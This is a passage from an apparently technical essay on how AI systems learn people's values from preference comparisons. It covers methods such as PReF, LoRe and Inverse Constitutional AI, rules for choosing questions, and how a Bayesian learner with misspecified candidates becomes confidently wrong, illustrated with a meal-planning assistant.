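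Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on simulated users, each with two of 14 possible traits, such as a preference for long or for short responses. PReF scored 77 per cent after 5 answers from a new user, 83 per cent after 10 and 85 per cent after 20. The paper describes this score in one place as a win rate over unpersonalised responses and in another as a measure of how well the model predicts preferences. In a separate test on PRISM, with 40 answers per user, adding components beyond the sixth brought little improvement. Each added component can describe finer differences between people but adds another weight to estimate from each user's answers.

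The researchers also recruited 28 volunteers. Each compared 15 pairs of responses so that PReF could learn their weights, and then 15 more pairs, each made up of a GPT-4o response and a personalised version of it. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 57.4 to 76.6 per cent). This is good evidence that about 15 answers can be useful for real people, although the study measured their preferences about responses and not their deeper values.

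It is less clear how these methods compare. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) compares a newer method with LoRe and PReF on simulated users with very diverse preferences. For new users, the newer method predicted 95.1 per cent of choices, a single shared model 90.5, LoRe 88.6 and PReF 81.1. In Bose and colleagues' own test with users of this kind, LoRe reached 93.3 per cent with nine examples per new user, and the single model reached 86.4. The two set-ups evidently differed, since a reward model without further training scored 58.9 per cent in the newer test and 76.1 per cent in the older one. Each paper reports the best results for its own method, so we would need an independent comparison to know which works best.

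### People whom the components leave out

The components reflect whatever varies most among the people who supplied the data. This can leave a minority badly served even when average accuracy is high. Suppose 1,000 people choose dishes without mistakes. Of these, 495 care only about health, 495 only about price and 10 only about animal welfare, and these three qualities are unrelated across the dishes. A system limited to two components minimizes average squared error by using them for health and price.

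This system accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in people's rewards. For the ten people who care about animals it accounts for none, so it predicts their choices no better than a coin toss. Overall it still predicts 99.5 per cent of choices correctly, since 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 50 = 99.5. If an eleventh person who cares about animals joins, the system can change their weights on health and price, but no choice of weights will represent their concern for animals.

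Average accuracies such as those for LoRe and PReF cannot rule out this problem. Using a language model as the judge may also hide it. Bose and colleagues warn that such judges often learn from pooled preferences, favour the dominant patterns and undervalue those of minorities.

A system that learns its components from simulated people faces the same problem, because it can only learn the differences that the simulation's designers thought of. PReF learned the components for its 28 volunteers from simulated users who differed on seven attributes. If a volunteer cared about something unrelated to those attributes, PReF had no component for it.

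Adding components can help only if enough people in the data hold the minority value and the comparisons reveal it. A designer could also give minority users more weight when fitting the components, but this requires knowing who they are. In LoRe, each user's weights on the components must be non-negative and sum to one, so LoRe can represent somebody who dislikes what one component rewards only if another component rewards the opposite. PReF avoids this restriction by allowing negative weights.

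### Principles inferred from comparisons

Candidates can also be sentences, such as "prefer the dish without meat". People can read and object to a sentence much more easily than a component made of thousands of numbers.

The idea is older than today's language models. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe an earlier method from machine ethics that uses a list of actions' ethical features to learn principles from people's preferences between those actions. They object that the principles may be unrelated to people's actual values, and that the method assumes everyone has the same preferences.

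*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) starts from people's comparisons and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. It reverses Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles. In the inverse method, a language model suggests principles that could explain individual choices. The method then merges similar suggestions, tests how well each one predicts the recorded choices, and keeps the best.

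A principle can serve as a hypothesis about a person's values. Suppose the person has made ten choices between dishes. "Prefer the dish without meat" agrees with nine of them and "prefer the healthier dish" with seven. If people follow their principle 90 per cent of the time, each additional agreement multiplies the odds by nine, so the ten choices favour the first principle by 9² = 81 to 1.

When a person has given only ten answers, however, a long list of suggested principles is likely to include some that fit by accident. A principle unrelated to the person's choices has an 11/1,024 chance, or about 1.1 per cent, of agreeing with at least nine of the ten. If a language model proposes 100 such principles and each fits or fails independently, the chance that at least one fits this well is about 66 per cent. The system can guard against this by testing the principles on further answers, or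 by giving implausible principles a low prior probability.

The effect of even a readable principle depends on how the language model interprets it. Two people may both accept "prefer humane food" but disagree about whether free-range chicken qualifies. The language model has to decide what "humane" means, and the written list does not show what it decided. The method also cannot find a value that the language model never proposes or that people cannot easily put into words.

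### The implicit prior of a pretrained language model

A designer can give the task to a *pretrained* language model, which has already learned from a large body of text, instead of specifying features, named values or principles. Given a record that someone chose bean stew over chicken nuggets and replaced a burger with soup, the model may infer that they avoid meat, because many people in its training text do. It may then recommend lentils without further questions.

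In effect, training gives the model a prior over what people might want, which the person's description or examples then narrow down. Because the prior covers so many possible people, it is much less likely than the assistant's two candidates to leave out animal welfare altogether.

A broad prior may still make poor predictions about a particular person. Some PRISM participants wrote their own *system prompts*, standing instructions for how a language model should respond. Shenfeld and colleagues found that responses based on these prompts beat unpersonalised ones 61.9 per cent of the time. PReF's responses beat them 76.7 per cent of the time after 5 comparisons and 80.2 per cent after 10. In this test, personalising responses from a few choices worked better than using people's own descriptions of what they wanted. But language models simulated the users' preferences and judged the responses,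 so the exact difference may not hold for real people.

Pretrained models also shape methods whose assumptions look more explicit. LoRe's components are weighted sums of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model calculates for each response. Bose and colleagues keep these numbers fixed in their experiments. The numbers restrict the reward as a designer's feature list does, but it is hard to say what each one measures.

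Gaps in a language model's prior are hard to find because there is no list of candidates to check, whereas anyone who looks at the assistant's two candidates can see that animal welfare is missing. We can describe an imaginary person who cares about animals and see what the model recommends, but a good result shows only that the model handles that description, and a bad one may be due to the wording. The prior may also include a value but give it such a low probability that a few choices would not make it likely. This seems most likely for values that people rarely write about.

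### The five sources compared

The feedback column gives the amounts from the tests and proofs above, which are not all minimum requirements.

| Source | Fixed beforehand | Learned from the person | Feedback | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's features | The features | A weight for each feature | Comparisons among p + 1 options if people report exact strengths; more for simple choices | Anything the features do not measure |
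| Named values | The names, then the shared groundings | A weight for each value | 7,000 to 10,000 comparisons for the groundings, then an agent's complete policy | Unlisted values, personal meanings of a name, opposition to a listed value |
| Components from many people | The components | A few weights | About 4 to 50 comparisons | Values too rare among earlier users to get a component |
| Written principles | The language model that proposes and applies them | Which principles fit the person's choices | Grows with the number of principles tested | Values the model does not propose or people cannot put into words |
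| Pretrained language model | The network and its implicit prior | Whatever a description or examples add | One written description or a few examples | Hard to tell, because there is no list |

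## Choosing which questions to ask

Wherever the candidates come from, the learner still has to single one out from the person's answers, and some questions make this much faster than others. An *active query* is a question that the learner chooses because it expects the answer to be informative. The learner takes a pool of possible questions and calculates how probable each answer is under each candidate. It uses these probabilities to score each question, asks the person the highest-scoring one, and updates the candidates' probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then scores the pool again and repeats the process.

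Planning the whole series of questions at once would be better than picking them one at a time. But as Bıyık, Palan and colleagues point out in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. They prove that three times as many questions, picked one at a time, provide at least 95 per cent of the information that the best possible series would.

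### Three ways to score a question

Suppose the meal-planning assistant now has four equally likely candidates for what the person cares about: low salt, high protein, low price or short cooking time. As before, 10 per cent of answers are slips. A question offers two dishes, and each candidate usually predicts that the person will prefer one of them. The predictions may split two against two or three against one, or all four may be the same.

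Sadigh and colleagues (2017) choose questions by *volume removal*. After an answer, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one. Before rescaling, they add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the volume removed. A question's score is the average volume removed, 1 − Σ P(a)², where P(a) is the overall probability of answer a. For a two–two split, each answer has a probability of 0.5, so the score is 0.5.

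*Information gain*, the rule that Bıyık and colleagues recommend, measures how much an answer reduces the learner's uncertainty about the candidates. With H for uncertainty in bits, it can be written as

information gain = H(answer) − average over candidates of H(answer, given the candidate)

The first term is how uncertain the learner is about the answer. The second is how uncertain it would still be if it knew the person's values. If the person slips 10 per cent of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. In a two–two split, the first term is one bit, so the gain is 0.53 bits. In a three–one split, the more probable answer has a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the first term is 0.88 bits and the gain is 0.41 bits.

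Selecting questions by *expected regret* takes into account how the learner will use the answer. The regret of a decision is the reward it loses compared with the best decision for that person. Suppose the assistant must choose between two weekly menus. The standard menu is worth 0 points to a person who cares about salt and 10 to the other three kinds of people. The low-salt menu is worth 10 to the person who cares about salt and 6 to the others. Without asking anything, the assistant should choose the standard menu, and its expected regret is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

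A three–one question that sets salt against the other concerns reduces the expected regret to 0.55. If the answer points to salt, the salt candidate's probability rises to 0.75 and the assistant switches menus, with an expected regret of 1. If it points away from salt, the assistant keeps the standard menu, with an expected regret of 0.36. A two–two question that puts salt and protein on the same side leaves an expected regret of 1.35, because its answer does not distinguish the salt candidate from the protein candidate.

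| Question | Volume removed | Information gain | Expected regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates split two–two | 0.50 | 0.53 bits | 1.35 |
| Candidates split three–one | 0.42 | 0.41 bits | 0.55 |
| Every candidate predicts a coin toss | 0.50 | 0 | 2.5 |
| All candidates favour the same dish | 0.18 | 0 | 2.5 |

Information gain therefore favours the two–two question, while expected regret favours the three–one question. Expected regret is the better guide when the assistant has one known decision to make, but it requires a list of possible decisions and their rewards. Information gain suits a system that will use what it learns for many purposes.

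The third row shows a flaw in volume removal. If both dishes are the same soup, every candidate gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Either answer halves all four probabilities, and rescaling restores them, so the answer reveals nothing even though it is as uncertain as possible. Volume removal still gives this question its highest possible score, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that the same is true whenever the options are identical. They explain that the rule works in practice only because the search for the best question usually stops at a different question that scores higher than similar ones. Even then, the questions can be hard to answer. For example, a robot that might move at any speed up to 10 metres per second may ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

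Information gain gives such questions its lowest score and takes no more computation than volume removal. It also led to faster learning in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations. Users found its questions easier, both in simulation and with a real robot.

Information gain can also determine when to stop. If each question has a cost in bits, the learner should stop once no question's expected information gain exceeds its cost. Suppose the assistant with only "health" and "price" gets two answers that both favour "health". The expected gain was 0.53 bits for the first question and 0.21 for the second, and would be 0.03 for a third. If each question costs 0.1 bits, the assistant stops after two answers, with odds of 81 to 1 for "health". It would stop at the same point, with the same odds, for the person who chose both dishes because they contained no meat.

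### What active queries save

Zhao and Jun (2026) show in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that the number of questions saved depends on which comparisons are difficult. In their problem, a system must learn which option people prefer in every comparison in a fixed pool. Many earlier methods ask about the comparisons where the estimated difference in reward is least certain. Zhao and Jun argue that this wastes questions. If the estimated difference is 5, give or take 3, the better option is already clear, but if it is 0.1, give or take 0.5, either option could be better.

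Their bound on the number of answers therefore depends on the particular problem. Its leading term is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of V(z, λ) / (w · z)²

Here z is the difference in features between the two options, and w · z is the true difference in reward. λ lists the share of questions given to each comparison, and V(z, λ)/n is roughly the variance of the estimated difference after n questions. Near ties have a small denominator, so they determine how many answers the system needs. Zhao and Jun prove that no reliable method can improve on this term by more than a constant, which depends on how large the reward differences are.

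They also propose a simple rule, which is to choose the comparison whose margin of error most exceeds its estimated difference. Suppose each of d comparisons tests a separate feature, and the true differences are all 1 except for one, which is a small ε. A method based only on uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it keeps repeating every comparison until the hardest one is settled. The new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200.

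The full guarantee requires far more answers than this example suggests. Zhao and Jun's main algorithm begins with a warm-up, which by their formula would take more than three million answers for the 15-feature problem they used for testing. They tested a simplified version with a warm-up of 75 answers. On Anthropic's dataset of human choices between responses, the simple rule led to better predictions of held-out choices than five other methods, including random selection, on average over 50 runs. In a second test, each method's reward model picked the best of eight responses. The simple rule's picks did better overall when judged by two other reward models, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

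Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared selection rules on a larger scale. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models wrote responses, a rule picked two of them, and another language model judged which was better. The researchers used the chosen pairs both to fine-tune a language model directly and to train a separate reward model. The numbers below are gains over the starting model, averaged across four benchmarks for fine-tuning and measured on one benchmark for reward models.

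| Rule for picking the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that may be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| A strong response and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| One probably good and one probably bad response (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

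The last two rules, which Melikidze and colleagues introduced, did much better than random choice. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. The three established rules did worse than random choice for fine-tuning. For reward models, InfoMax beat random choice by 0.019, just below the 0.02 the researchers treat as significant, and the other two did worse. The reduction in data was also smaller for reward models, where the new rules needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

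The fine-tuning results provide little evidence about how to learn what people value, because the method with the best score, +0.137, doesn't ask anybody. It always pairs a large model's response with a small model's and assumes that the large model's is better. The same method did worst for reward models, at +0.100. Melikidze and colleagues' preference for large gaps also seems to conflict with Zhao and Jun's advice to concentrate on near ties. This may be partly because the two teams had different aims. Near ties matter most for ranking every pair correctly, while a clear contrast gives a language model a better example to imitate.

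### Choosing the objective as well as the comparison

A system that learns several values can also choose which value to ask about. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats "which response is more helpful?" and "which is less harmful?" as separate questions about the same pair of responses. The method uses a small model for each objective to predict the answer. A question's score is the gap between this prediction and the preference of the language model being trained, multiplied by a measure of how new the question is for that objective.

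They gave each method 1,800 answers and tested it with three language models on three datasets, which had two, four and five objectives. Their method had the highest average reward in all nine combinations. Its largest lead over random choice was 10.72 to 9.37, on the dataset with two objectives. On the other two datasets, where scores were between 67 and 81, it led by 0.09 to 0.65 points. Of two earlier active methods, one scored below random choice in seven of the nine combinations and the other in five, though many of these differences were tiny. Reward models supplied the answers in place of people, so the experiment did not include human judges' mistakes and changes of mind.

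Vu and colleagues also found that leaving out pairs on which the objectives conflict lowered the average reward in all nine combinations. Similarly, the assistant can learn whether health or price matters more to the person only by asking about pairs in which the healthier dish is more expensive.

The method gives a question a score of zero if the language model and the predictor both give each answer a probability of one half. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that the score therefore measures expected change, not uncertainty. But a single prediction of one half can arise in two ways. Every candidate may give each answer a probability of one half, in which case the answer doesn't help the learner choose between them. Or half the candidates may strongly favor one answer and half the other, which makes the question the most useful one in the example with four candidates. A learner can distinguish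 these cases only if it keeps several candidates.

### Asking in words about missing information

A robot can also ask about a feature directly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person showing a robot arm how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell from these movements alone whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

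Merker and colleagues express this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(movement) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

If the person paid no attention to feature i, then βᵢ is zero and the weight wᵢ drops out of the formula. Every value of wᵢ then fits the demonstrations equally well.

To find such features, the system measures how much each one varies across the demonstrations. Features that a person controls tend to vary little. The system compares the observed variation with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or did not matter, and calculates which set of features the person probably neglected. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take that distance into account. When it learns from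 the new demonstrations, it gives a high β to the features it asked about and a low β to the rest. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then tested the questions with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. On a scale where the best and worst movements are one point apart, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when people heard the explanation. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when they watched the robot.

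Much of this difference came from how the system weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without that weighting, the result after an explanation was −0.017, about as bad as in the other conditions. This weighting makes sense only if the system knows what people were attending to, so the explanation still helps by supplying that knowledge. The explanation did not significantly reduce people's workload. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

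The experiment with people tested the wording of the question but not the method for finding it, because the explanation always named the right feature. With this method, the robot also never asks about a feature missing from its list.

### The question on which all candidates agree

This limit applies to every rule that scores questions by what the candidates predict. The assistant that considers only health and price might offer a choice between a vegan burger and a healthier, cheaper soup made with factory-farmed chicken. Under both candidates, the person chooses the soup with probability 0.9. The assistant's uncertainty about the answer is 0.47 bits, and it would still be 0.47 bits if the assistant knew which candidate was right. The information gain is therefore zero, so the assistant will always prefer a question in which one option is healthier and the other is cheaper.

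This would have been the best question to ask the person who cares about animals. They would choose the burger, which neither candidate expects. But both candidates gave that answer a probability of 0.1, so it would not change the odds between them. The odds would stay the same even if the person chose the vegan dish in nine out of ten such questions, which has a probability of about one in 110 million under either candidate. The assistant therefore needs a separate test of whether its candidates fit the answers at all.

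Other questions can sometimes reveal the problem too. If animal welfare is unrelated to health and price, then when the healthier of two dishes is also more expensive, this person will choose it only about half the time. Either hypothesis would predict far fewer mistakes. But if the healthier dishes in those questions are the ones without meat, as in the canteen example, "health" will predict nearly every answer. Then only a pair in which one dish is both healthier and cheaper could show that "health" is wrong.

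### Active queries when every candidate is wrong

The choice of questions can also affect which wrong candidate the assistant settles on. Suppose a person likes moderately spicy food, but the assistant's only candidates are "the spicier the better" and "the milder the better". The mild dishes in its pool differ by one point of heat and the hot ones by four. In the assistant's feedback model, under each candidate, the person has a 0.9 probability of choosing the dish that candidate ranks higher when both dishes are hot, but only 0.63 when both are mild. A question about hot dishes is therefore expected to give 0.53 bits of information and one about mild dishes 0.05, so the assistant keeps asking about hot dishes. The person chooses the milder one each time, and the assistant becomes convinced that they want their food as mild as possible.

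If nine in ten of the person's everyday choices are between mild dishes, where they prefer the spicier one, this conclusion is wrong nine times out of ten. Questions drawn at random from everyday choices would have led to the other candidate, "the spicier the better". For every ten questions, the nine about mild dishes would shift the log-odds by about 5.0 towards "spicier", and the one about hot dishes would shift them by 2.2 towards "milder". That candidate is also false, but it correctly predicts nine in ten of the person's choices.

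Statisticians call this problem *active learning bias*. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, study it in experiments where each new measurement is chosen based on the results so far. They find that the bias is more likely when the model is wrong, and that assuming more random variation in the observations reduces it. For the assistant, this would mean assuming that people make more slips. Each answer would then count for less. If the assistant assumes that people slip 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, the most it can learn from an answer falls from 0.53 to 0.28 bits, so it needs nearly twice as many answers.

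The danger may be greater for moral judgements, because people's moral views can shift during questioning and researchers don't agree on how people form them. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people answering moral questions, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They compared random questions with two active learning methods. One selects the pair of options closest to the boundary where the predicted answer changes. The other, a Bayesian method, selects the pair for which its hypotheses' predictions differ most.

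In some simulations, the learner's model was wrong. The simulated person might follow a short series of yes-or-no rules while the learner assumed a weighted sum, or the two might use different features, as when the assistant has no feature for animal welfare. Active questions still helped when the mismatch was small, but performed about as well as random ones when it was large. At best, active questions led to the most accurate weighted sum, which still made many errors.

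Changing preferences could do more harm. If the simulated person's values changed after the first few questions, the Bayesian method recovered well when there were few features. With many features and a drastic change, both active methods did as badly as random questions or worse, because they chose later questions based on outdated answers. The Bayesian method kept its advantage when noise came from mistakes the person made mainly on close decisions. When noise came from the person's underlying values varying between answers, active questions helped only if the variation was small.

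These results come entirely from simulated people, so they show which conditions make active questions fail but not how often those conditions occur with real people. They also suggest that when the model is wrong, active questions usually just fail to reduce the amount of feedback needed. The spice example shows that they can do worse than that, but that result depends on a particular combination of dishes and everyday choices.

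### Mixing in other questions

The simplest remedy is to ask some questions at random, as Nowak's safeguard does. The title of *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) lists three requirements for active learning when the model is wrong. Keswani and colleagues compared fully active with fully random questioning, so their results do not show how well a mixture would work.

Suppose the assistant with two candidates asks 20 of its 100 questions at random, and health, price and animal welfare are unrelated across dishes. In about ten of the random questions, one dish will be both healthier and cheaper. The answers to these ten can't distinguish health from price, so the assistant loses about a tenth of the information it could have gained. But the person who cares about animals will go against both candidates in about five of them. If either candidate were right, five or more slips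 in ten answers would have a probability of about 1 in 600.

Another remedy is to give each answer more weight if questions like it are common in everyday life but rare among those the assistant asked. In the spice example, answers about mild dishes would then count for more. This cannot work if the assistant never asks about mild dishes, so the assistant still needs to ask some questions at random.

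Random questions become less useful for showing that all the candidates are wrong as the number of candidates grows. Two unrelated candidates agree on half of all pairs, but ten all agree on only 1 pair in 512. A system with many candidates would do better to reserve a few questions for pairs on which all the candidates agree, and to ask some of these early. The pairs should be real dishes, because a person who cares about animals cannot show it when choosing between invented dishes described only by a health score and a price.

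## How a learner becomes certain of the wrong values

Suppose the meal-planning assistant never asks about pairs of dishes on which "health" and "price" agree. It asks the person who cares about animals to choose between a healthier meal and a cheaper one twenty times. The person always picks the meal that is kinder to animals. Healthy meals often contain little meat, so the person picks the healthier meal 13 times and the cheaper one 7 times.

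Each choice of the healthier meal multiplies the odds for "health" over "price" by nine, and each choice of the cheaper one divides them by nine. Starting from even odds, the twenty answers give

9¹³ / 9⁷ = 9⁶ = 531,441

to 1 in favour of "health". The assistant now gives "health" a probability of 99.9998 per cent, although health played no part in any of the choices.

### One small probability divided by a smaller one

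The learner becomes certain when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities. If "health" is true, the probability of exactly these twenty answers is 0.9¹³ × 0.1⁷, or about 1 in 39 million. If "price" is true, it is about 1 in 21 trillion. Rescaling divides both numbers by their sum, which gives "health" a probability of almost one and "price" a probability of almost zero. The result would be the same if both numbers were a thousand times larger, because only their ratio matters.

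Any particular series of twenty answers is unlikely beforehand, so a small probability is not a bad sign in itself. The number of slips is more revealing. A person who cared about health would average two slips in twenty questions, and the chance of seven or more is about 1 in 420. That is a good reason to doubt "health", but Bayes' rule does not take it into account. It only compares "health" with "price", which needs 13 slips to explain the same answers.

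If the learner considers only one candidate, that candidate has probability one before the first question. The probability stays at one whatever the person chooses, because rescaling divides the candidate's weight by itself.

### Berk's theorem

In the long run, the learner's probabilities gather on the candidate that comes closest to predicting the answers, whether or not it is correct. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If P(y) is the actual probability of answer y and Q(y) is the probability that a candidate gives it, the divergence is

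D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

For each answer y, the fraction P(y)/Q(y) is the answer's true probability divided by the probability the candidate predicted. The divergence is the average logarithm of this fraction over the answers people actually give. It is zero if the candidate gets every probability right, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

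Suppose the person goes on choosing the healthier meal 65 per cent of the time. Then

D for "health" = 0.65 ln(0.65/0.9) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.1) = 0.227 nats

D for "price" = 0.65 ln(0.65/0.1) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.9) = 0.886 nats

The *pseudo-true candidate* is the one with the smallest divergence, which here is "health".

With two candidates, each answer adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio to the log-odds. By the law of large numbers, the average addition approaches its expected value, which is the difference between the two divergences, 0.886 − 0.227 = 0.659 nats per question. Over twenty questions, this comes to about 13.2 nats, and e to that power is the 531,441 we calculated before. As long as the difference is positive, the log-odds grow without limit and the probability of "health" approaches one.

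The theorem requires the answers to keep coming from the same distribution. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) point out in *Active learning with a misspecified prior* that the answers also must not depend on anything the learner does. The prior must not exclude the pseudo-true candidate. The other conditions are technical and easy to satisfy when the list of candidates is finite and every candidate gives every possible answer some probability, as the assistant's candidates do.

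Berk's theorem also covers cases where several candidates tie for the smallest divergence. The learner's total probability for the tied candidates then approaches 1, but the split among them may never settle. Ties are rare when the list of candidates is finite. For continuous parameters, *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) notes that a large class of well-behaved distributions has a single best point.

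A learner can become falsely certain even when its hypotheses are equally bad. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example with two equally bad candidates for the probability of an event, 0.2 and 0.8, where there is a considerable chance that the learner will be strongly convinced of one of them.

The same can happen to the assistant if animal welfare is unrelated to health and price, so that the person picks the healthier meal half the time. On average, the log-odds then favour neither candidate, but chance still moves them away from zero. After 100 questions, there is a 76 per cent chance that the number of healthier choices differs from the number of cheaper ones by at least four. The odds are then at least 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1 in favour of one candidate. Later answers may reverse the odds and make the assistant just as sure of the other candidate.

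The same paper describes a worse case, from 2007 work by Grünwald and Langford. With infinitely many candidates, there can be so many bad ones that the posterior always puts most of its weight on a bad candidate, though which one keeps changing.

### More answers of the same kind

If the assistant doubts its conclusion and asks more questions that set health against price, it makes the problem worse. Its rule for choosing queries selects questions of this kind. The table assumes that the person keeps choosing the healthier meal 65 per cent of the time.

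| Questions | Healthier meal chosen | Odds for "health" over "price" | Chance of so many slips if "health" were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 531,441 to 1 | 1 in 420 |
| 40 | 26 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ to 1 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 100 | 65 | 4 × 10²⁸ to 1 | 1 in 69 billion |

As the answers accumulate, the assistant becomes more certain of "health", even though the evidence against "health" also becomes stronger. The answers favour "health" over "price" because 65 per cent is well above one half, but that figure is too far below 90 per cent for "health" to explain them.

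A continuous set of weights would let the assistant describe milder preferences, but the missing value would still distort its description. Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, analyse a similar error in judgements about people. In their example, a school and the job market both wrongly believe that a student, Alice, has low natural ability. They never revise this belief, but they do revise their beliefs about how much she gains from studying. When Alice does well, they conclude that studying is especially effective for her.

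For instance, suppose Alice scores 15 on average, of which 10 comes from ability and 5 from studying. If society is certain that her ability contributes only 8, it will conclude that studying contributes 7. This total matches her average score exactly, so more scores will only make society more certain of the wrong split. In the same way, the assistant cannot give any weight to animal welfare, so it attributes choices made for the sake of animals to the features it has.

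### When health and welfare part

An assistant that only had to predict answers to similar questions would not do too badly using "health", which predicts 13 of the 20 choices, compared with 7 for "price" and an average of 10 for a coin toss. But "health" becomes less reliable when the healthier meals are no longer the kinder ones, as in the canteen that began to serve healthy chicken.

Suppose the person's supermarket introduces a range of lean chicken and fish meals. In eight out of ten new choices, the healthier meal contains meat or fish and the cheaper one doesn't. The person hasn't changed, but they now want the healthier meal only 20 per cent of the time, while the assistant expects them to want it 90 per cent of the time. If the assistant orders meals on its own, it will get eight out of ten orders wrong.

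If the assistant continues to ask, its conclusion changes. For every ten questions, the person picks the healthier meal twice and the cheaper one eight times, which divides the odds in favour of "health" by 9⁶. After ten questions, the odds are back to even. After twenty, they are 531,441 to 1 in favour of "price", which is also wrong. As with the spicy dishes, the mix of questions determines which wrong candidate the assistant favours.

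An assistant that had asked 100 of the original questions would need 50 new answers, not ten, to get back to even odds. The person gave all the additional original answers for a reason other than health, but the assistant still counts them as evidence for "health", so the new answers must outweigh them.

### Uncertainty, bad priors and missing candidates

False certainty is easy to confuse with ordinary uncertainty. If the candidates include the right one, more answers can resolve the uncertainty, and the assistant's probabilities give a fair idea of how much it still has to learn. For the person who cares about animals, which is not among the candidates, the probabilities show only how well "health" fits their answers compared with "price".

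The other problem is a bad prior. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) shows that a prior that doesn't match reality can make conclusions misleading. The paper also notes that the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, under suitable conditions, but this helps little when the sample is small, as it often is for a value learner with sparse feedback.

But if the designer had included "animal welfare", even at odds of one to a million against "health", the seven answers in which the person chose the cheaper meal would have made it more probable than "health", by the same calculation as before. The assistant with two candidates treats those answers as mistakes.

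If the learner's set of hypotheses leaves out the person's true values, asking more questions cannot help it learn them, because a purely Bayesian agent can never assign any probability to a process that its prior excludes (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023, *Which misspecifications persist*).

### When the learner's actions decide what it sees

So far, the questions have come from a fixed mix, but in practice a system often learns from the results of its own decisions. An assistant that serves only cheap menus sees how the person reacts to them but learns nothing new about the alternatives.

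Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyze the simplest case, with two possible actions and two candidate models. Their learner uses *Thompson sampling*. Each round, it picks a model at random in proportion to its current probability, takes the action that is best under that model, observes a reward, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Because the less probable model still has some chance of being picked, the learner tries both actions while it is unsure.

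Suppose the assistant serves either a healthy or a cheap menu each week, and the person rates it. The person likes both menus because both happen to be mostly meatless. Ratings average 0.8 for the healthy menu and 0.6 for the cheap one, and vary randomly around these averages with a variance of 1. The "health" model predicts an average of 1 for the healthy menu and 0 for the cheap one, and the "price" model predicts the reverse.

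When ratings follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is half the squared difference between the true and predicted averages. In a week with the healthy menu, this is 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats for "health" and 0.8²/2 = 0.32 for "price", so the rating favours "health" by 0.30 nats on average. In a week with the cheap menu, the divergence is 0.6²/2 = 0.18 for "health" and 0.4²/2 = 0.08 for "price", so the rating favours "price" by 0.10 nats on average.

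Each menu thus produces evidence for the model that recommends it. If a few unusual ratings make "price" more probable, the assistant serves the cheap menu more often, which produces more evidence for "price". When the probability of "health" is 25 per cent, the assistant serves the healthy menu one week in four, and the 0.30 nats of evidence for "health" from that week equal the total from the other three weeks, which each add 0.10 nats for "price". Below 25 per cent, the evidence favours "price" on average.

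Dai and colleagues prove that a learner in this situation eventually becomes certain of one model, and that chance determines which. If the assistant starts with even odds, its probability of settling on "price" is roughly 23 per cent, treating changes in the log-odds as continuous. From then on, it serves the cheap menu almost every week, and the person loses 0.2 points a week compared with the healthy menu. After 100 weeks of the cheap menu, the odds for "price" have grown by a factor of about 22,000 on average, and the assistant hardly ever serves the menu that could change them.

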